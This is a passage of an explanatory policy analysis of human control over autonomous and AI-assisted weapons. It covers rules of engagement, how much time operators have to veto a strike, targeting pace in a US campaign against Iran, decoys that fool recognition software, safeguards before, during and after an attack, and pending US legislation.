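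The 2023 text replaced one from 2012 and was apparently still in force in July 2026. That month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous avoids senior review, even if it is as easy to deceive as an autonomous one.

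### Rules of engagement

During an attack, crews follow their rules of engagement (ROE), the military's orders on when, where and against what they may use force. ROE can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. Most are secret, though some older ones are public.

Rules of engagement often require positive identification, a set degree of certainty about a target, before an attack. A card that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. Troops who lacked that certainty had to ask a higher commander.

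That definition does not require the target to be what it looks like. If a dummy tank counts as a legitimate target, the object that scored 3.5 has an 89 percent chance of being legitimate without decoys and a 95 percent chance with them. A rule requiring 90 percent certainty would therefore permit the attack only when decoys are present. A force that wants to save munitions needs a separate rule on how sure its operators must be that a tank is real. Neither rule helps much if operators only have to feel certain, because a good dummy makes them feel certain. A requirement for a particular kind of evidence, such as an image from a second sensor, would be harder to satisfy by mistake.

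Air-defence crews also receive a weapons control status, which commanders can change as the situation changes:

| Status | What a crew may fire at | A friendly jet that doesn't answer IFF | A decoy that flies like an enemy drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | At risk | Likely to draw fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | Safer, unless it also seems hostile | Still likely to draw fire |
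| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | Safest, unless it seems to be attacking | Draws fire only if it seems to be attacking |

Going from "free" to "tight" works somewhat like raising the threshold. It protects airliners and friendly jets that the crew can't identify, at the risk of letting more missiles through. It does much less against decoys, because their makers try to imitate whatever the crew treats as a sign of an enemy.

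American standing rules allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent under any weapons control status. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 fired in self-defence, so a stricter status alone might not have saved the aircraft. A decoy that looked like a missile heading for the battery could also draw fire, even under "weapons hold".

All of these orders depend on someone who can apply them during the attack. For a weapon that selects its own targets, commanders have to convert the orders before launch into an area, a time limit, a list of target classes and a threshold. Commanders can radio a crew to switch from "free" to "hold" during a raid, but a munition that has lost its link will keep the settings it had at launch.

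## Which safeguards still work when time is short

An order to stop an attack helps only if it reaches the weapon in time. For a drone, the time available depends mainly on its speed and how far from the target it locks on. The table combines the recognition ranges that CSIS reports from Ukraine with an assumed speed of 100 km/h. The last column leaves out the final 200 to 300 metres, where portable jammers can cut the link, and another two or three seconds for lag.

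| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Time in which a veto can still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 s | 0–2 s |
| 1 km | 36 s | 22–27 s |
| 2 km | 72 s | 58–63 s |

An earlier lock-on gives the pilot more time but a poorer view. A vehicle at 2 kilometres covers about 1/44 as many pixels as it does at 300 metres, so the pilot may spend much of the extra minute looking at a blur. The view is best near the end of the approach, when jamming may already have cut the link.

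Air-defence crews have even less control over how much time they have. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute. Pilots on the other side of such an engagement depend on warnings, and a warning that takes 20 minutes is useless against a missile already in flight. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* relays a claim by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, that AI has cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

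Slower threats leave more time. At an assumed 180 km/h, a propeller drone detected 30 kilometres away arrives in ten minutes. But if 20 arrive together and one crew must handle them all, the crew has an average of 30 seconds for each. Decoys shorten that further.

### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran, Defense One reported, citing military fact sheets and statements. That averages one target every 86 seconds or less, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because teams can work in parallel. If each review took 20 minutes, 14 teams working around the clock could keep up.

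Planners can also do much of the targeting work before a war starts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning a day's air sorties. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* that Epic Fury followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against its targets.

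The pace later fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, or roughly one every four minutes. The slower pace doesn't mean the later reviews were more careful, because planners may have had to find more of those targets during the fighting.

According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions. Both statements can be true even if the person deciding has very little time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, calling the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small." Feldstein gives no figure, so it is hard to judge whether the reviews were meaningful.

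*The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli for RUSI, a British defence think tank, blames haste for the attack on the school in Minab. It contrasts the campaign with Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had matched weapons to targets well in advance. According to the commentary, the data behind the Minab strike were about nine years out of date, and the compressed targeting cycle removed the time in which someone would have checked them.

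Caine's account makes that explanation doubtful. If the building had been on a target list for months or years, there was plenty of time to check it. The commentary makes a narrower and more convincing point, that nothing in the process required anyone to check whether the old information was still true. If comparing a building with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, 21 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in one eight-hour shift, which is little work for a campaign planned over such a long period.

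### Speed that physics imposes and speed that forces choose

A crew under missile attack can't get more time to decide. If the crew does nothing, the missile may hit, so holding fire is not necessarily the safe choice. This is the strongest reason for letting a supervised weapon fire automatically at incoming missiles.

Most attacks on ground targets leave time to check. A headquarters or a bridge will usually still be there in an hour, so the attacker can wait. A mobile launcher leaves less time, because it may drive off or fire while the attacker is checking.

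Forces can also create their own emergencies. Once a drone with one camera and no way to turn back is a kilometre from its target, the pilot has only 36 seconds. The force could have avoided that time limit by buying a different drone or by not launching this one into an area with jamming.

The next table compares ten safeguards for a drone attacking a ground target at 100 km/h. The times are rough estimates.

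| Safeguard | Time needed during the attack | What people can know | What can defeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and target class | None | What was in the area recently | Decoys inside the area; false position data | Search models |
| Tests against decoys | None | Errors with known decoys | New decoys | Good evidence that unfamiliar conditions cause failures |
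| Threshold set by a commander | None | Error rates in tests | Lowering it to find camouflaged targets | Strong theory, few public field data |
| Approval of each attack | 10 s or more | What the sensor shows | Good decoys; jamming blocks the attack | Experiments without decoys |
| Veto | Several seconds, plus lag | What the sensor shows | Good decoys; jamming lets the attack continue | Accidents in which supervision failed |
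| Second look | About 1 s with another onboard sensor, 11 s for another angle | Whether the two views agree | Decoys that match both views | Models and partial tests |
| Abort when in doubt | About 1 s | That the evidence conflicts | Decoys that raise no doubt | Mostly reasoning |
| Strike review | None; takes days to months | What the weapon hit, if evidence survives | Unrecognised decoys; poor records | Good for finding human errors |
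| Retraining | None; takes days to weeks | Deceptions already discovered | The next deception | Good laboratory evidence |
| Suspending a target class | None, if ordered before launch | That decoys of this class exist | Decoys placed to trigger the suspension | Reasoning only |

### Decisions before launch

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of objects a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a car passes through the search area every five minutes, and the software has an independent 2.3 percent chance of declaring each one a target. A weapon that searches for half an hour has a 13 percent chance of declaring at least one car a target. If it searches for only two minutes, the chance is below 1 percent.

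Limits on time and area work without a radio link, provided the weapon can determine its position. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only end the engagement, so commanders must decide beforehand where a drone that cannot land should come down.

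A small search area does not protect civilians if commanders draw it around them. The Russian operators in Zaporizhzhia apparently sent their drone to one petrol station, a very tight geographic limit. Limiting the target class also helps. A weapon that may attack only tanks is probably safer on a road than one that may attack any military vehicle, since many military lorries resemble civilian ones. But this protection depends on how well the software recognises tanks.

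Commanders can use tests against decoys to decide when to narrow those limits further. The best test would use a separate team that changes its decoys and camouflage after seeing what the software detects. The results would list attacks on decoys separately from attacks on civilian objects. Even then, a good result would apply only to the deceptions the team had thought of.

The Pentagon's emphasis on speed could weaken such testing. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence is about military AI in general, and Hegseth may not have had target recognition in mind. But the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth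 Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The testing rules for autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, so the board might be able to waive some of them. It is unclear whether it would, since the directive has its own waiver procedure.

A threshold set by a commander also takes no time during the attack, and jamming can't change it. It protects civilians best if operators aren't allowed to lower it when the weapon starts missing camouflaged targets. But retraining the software can change how many buses a threshold such as 0.70 lets the weapon attack, so commanders need new test results before they approve the threshold again.

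### Checks during the attack

Approval and veto have opposite effects when the link fails, though they may look similar on an operator's screen. If jamming cuts the link, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire and misses targets, while one that attacks unless vetoed continues its attack because the operator can no longer veto it.

This difference disappears with terminal guidance if the link fails after lock-on, because the pilot has already given approval and can't withdraw it.

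An operator probably needs at least ten seconds to give a useful approval. Untrained participants in the aircraft-identification experiment struggled even without a time limit, and none of them had to recognise a decoy. An operator who knows decoys are in use may look for one, but more time with the same misleading image may not help.

A veto requires the operator to notice a mistake that the weapon is already making. When a drone locks on at 300 metres, jamming and lag leave almost no time for that. A lock at 1 kilometre may leave 25 seconds, but if one operator is supervising five drones that lock on at about the same time, that is five seconds for each. The Gettysburg shootdown suggests that people can be slow to intervene even when they have the authority and a working radio.

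A drone can take a second look at a target by itself, without a radio link. Flying a quarter circle around the target at 100 km/h, from 200 metres away, takes about 11 seconds and could reveal that a "tank" is flat or that a long vehicle is a bus. A drone with both a visible-light and an infrared camera could compare the two images almost immediately. Either check adds expense, weight or delay, and many small single-use drones may not have the sensors or fuel for them.

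Among the checks during an attack, a second look with a different sensor or from another angle seems the most promising when jamming is likely. In the search models, a second look was much less effective against good decoys than against ordinary clutter. A heated dummy with the right shape could pass both cameras. This weakness may matter less than it seems for protecting civilians, because few buses look like tanks from every side and also have a tank's heat pattern. Only parts of the idea have been tested publicly, such as in Reifschneider's comparison of a boat's appearance with its movement.

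Aborting when in doubt is quick, but the weapon or operator first needs a reason to doubt. Checking for a low confidence score isn't enough, because in the 2021 Air Force test the software was very confident and usually wrong. Disagreement between sensors, or a target label that keeps changing, would be a better signal.

An enemy can exploit a rule to abort when in doubt by disguising real targets, for example by painting army lorries like civilian ones. The attacker will then miss more of them. This seems acceptable in a ground attack that could wait, because the rule also spares real civilian lorries, but it may not be for a ship's crew deciding whether an approaching object is a missile.

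### Corrections after the attack

Reviewing a mistaken strike on a bus can't save its passengers, but it may protect people in the next bus. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis found that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and warned that AI that copies existing procedures can lead to the same error faster.

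Reviewers can't calculate how often AI contributes to mistakes unless they have records of which strikes used it. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians.

A useful record would include the sensor images, the software version, the scores, the threshold and what the operator saw. It should also cover objects that the weapon rejected, because a list of strikes omits any real targets it failed to recognize. The Department of Defense directive provides for collecting system data after initial operational testing, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will compare the data with what was on the ground.

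Engineers can use the results of such a review to retrain the weapon. Retraining works quite well against deceptions they have photographed, as the Dutch camouflage experiments showed, but the weapon may keep making the same mistake until the update arrives. Commanders could suspend the affected target class in the meantime. If Russian forces started using very good dummy launchers, for example, Ukrainian commanders could stop drones from selecting launchers on their own until engineers had tested an update. Operators could still attack a launcher after confirming it with a second sensor.

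An order to suspend autonomous attacks on launchers might take minutes, but drones already in the air without a link would not receive it. Commanders would also need a rule for ending the suspension. Otherwise, an enemy could put out a few cheap dummies and protect every real launcher from autonomous attack for months.

To protect civilians, a force should probably be quicker to suspend a target class when the enemy disguises real weapons as civilian objects than when it deploys dummy weapons. A dummy tank in an empty field mostly wastes ammunition, but software that learns to find rocket launchers disguised as civilian lorries may also attack ordinary lorries. There seems to be no public trial of either trigger for suspension.

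### Do human checks cost lives?

Delay can kill, because a launcher may fire at a city while an operator studies an image. In 2003, the Patriots intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and a slow approval process could have let some through. ARI, which is critical of autonomous weapons, accepts that the case for them is serious, partly because software can process information faster than any human team and so help a force act before its enemy.

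Machines may also identify some targets better than people do. Task & Purpose reports that retired general Joseph Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than humans. Speed doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a system that quickly finds a recent photograph of a building could prevent a mistake. People make terrible errors without AI too. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed the Vincennes shootdown on errors by an overwhelmed crew. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

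Whether a check saves lives depends on how much the delay helps real targets escape and how often the check stops a mistaken attack. Suppose a 30-second check raises a launcher's chance of escaping by 2 percentage points, and an escaped launcher goes on to kill five people on average. The delay then causes an average of 0.1 deaths per attack. If the check also stops one mistaken attack in every 50 attacks, and each of those would have killed ten people, it prevents 0.2 deaths per attack. If the delay instead raised the chance of escape by 10 points, it would cause 0.5 deaths per attack, more than the check prevents. When the target is a building, which can't move, the same delay causes almost no additional deaths.

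These numbers are invented, and militaries publish too little data to replace them with real ones. But they show why an argument for automatic missile defence doesn't apply to a planned attack on a building. Conley's example doesn't apply to such an attack either, because a false warning may send a pilot on an unnecessary detour, whereas a false target can get a family killed. It makes sense to send warnings within seconds but take longer to decide on attacks.

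Faster software can also leave more time for judgment. If it cuts a search for information from an hour to a minute, commanders can use the other 59 minutes to check the result or to attack more targets. Feldstein says the systems serve mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. If so, forces are using the time they save for more attacks.

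Whether machines identify targets better than people may depend on where they are used. A system that beats people on familiar vehicles may do worse after the enemy changes its camouflage, and the force using it may not notice for weeks. A person in the process offers some protection, but only if that person has evidence other than the system's and enough time to consider it. If neither is available, a smaller search area or a higher confidence threshold may protect civilians better than a hurried approval.

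Even if software correctly identifies a tank beside a clinic, someone still has to decide whether to attack it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. In an allied operation, the person deciding may be from another country. The RUSI commentary points out that national commanders can refuse to join a strike that breaks their own rules of engagement, a right known as a "red card", but they need to see the target and the evidence in time to use it.

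### What Washington is considering

The US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up these questions on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on the human rights implications of military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

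The operator experiments and the Patriot accidents support that concern. But nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a poor test of the opposing argument that delay leads to deaths.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Requiring planners to recheck old target data could do more to prevent another Minab than adding an approval just before launch. Without that requirement, applying the directive's current phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to planners might change little.

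The Pentagon is preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. The memo also sets early deadlines for guidance to the forces, robotics careers, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the nomination of a commander, which is due by 7 January.

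The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Planners who count only the price of a cheap drone may accept a lower threshold for attack than they would for an expensive missile, which would put buses at greater risk. Commanders could prevent this by setting separate limits for attacks on decoys and on civilian objects before the drones enter service.
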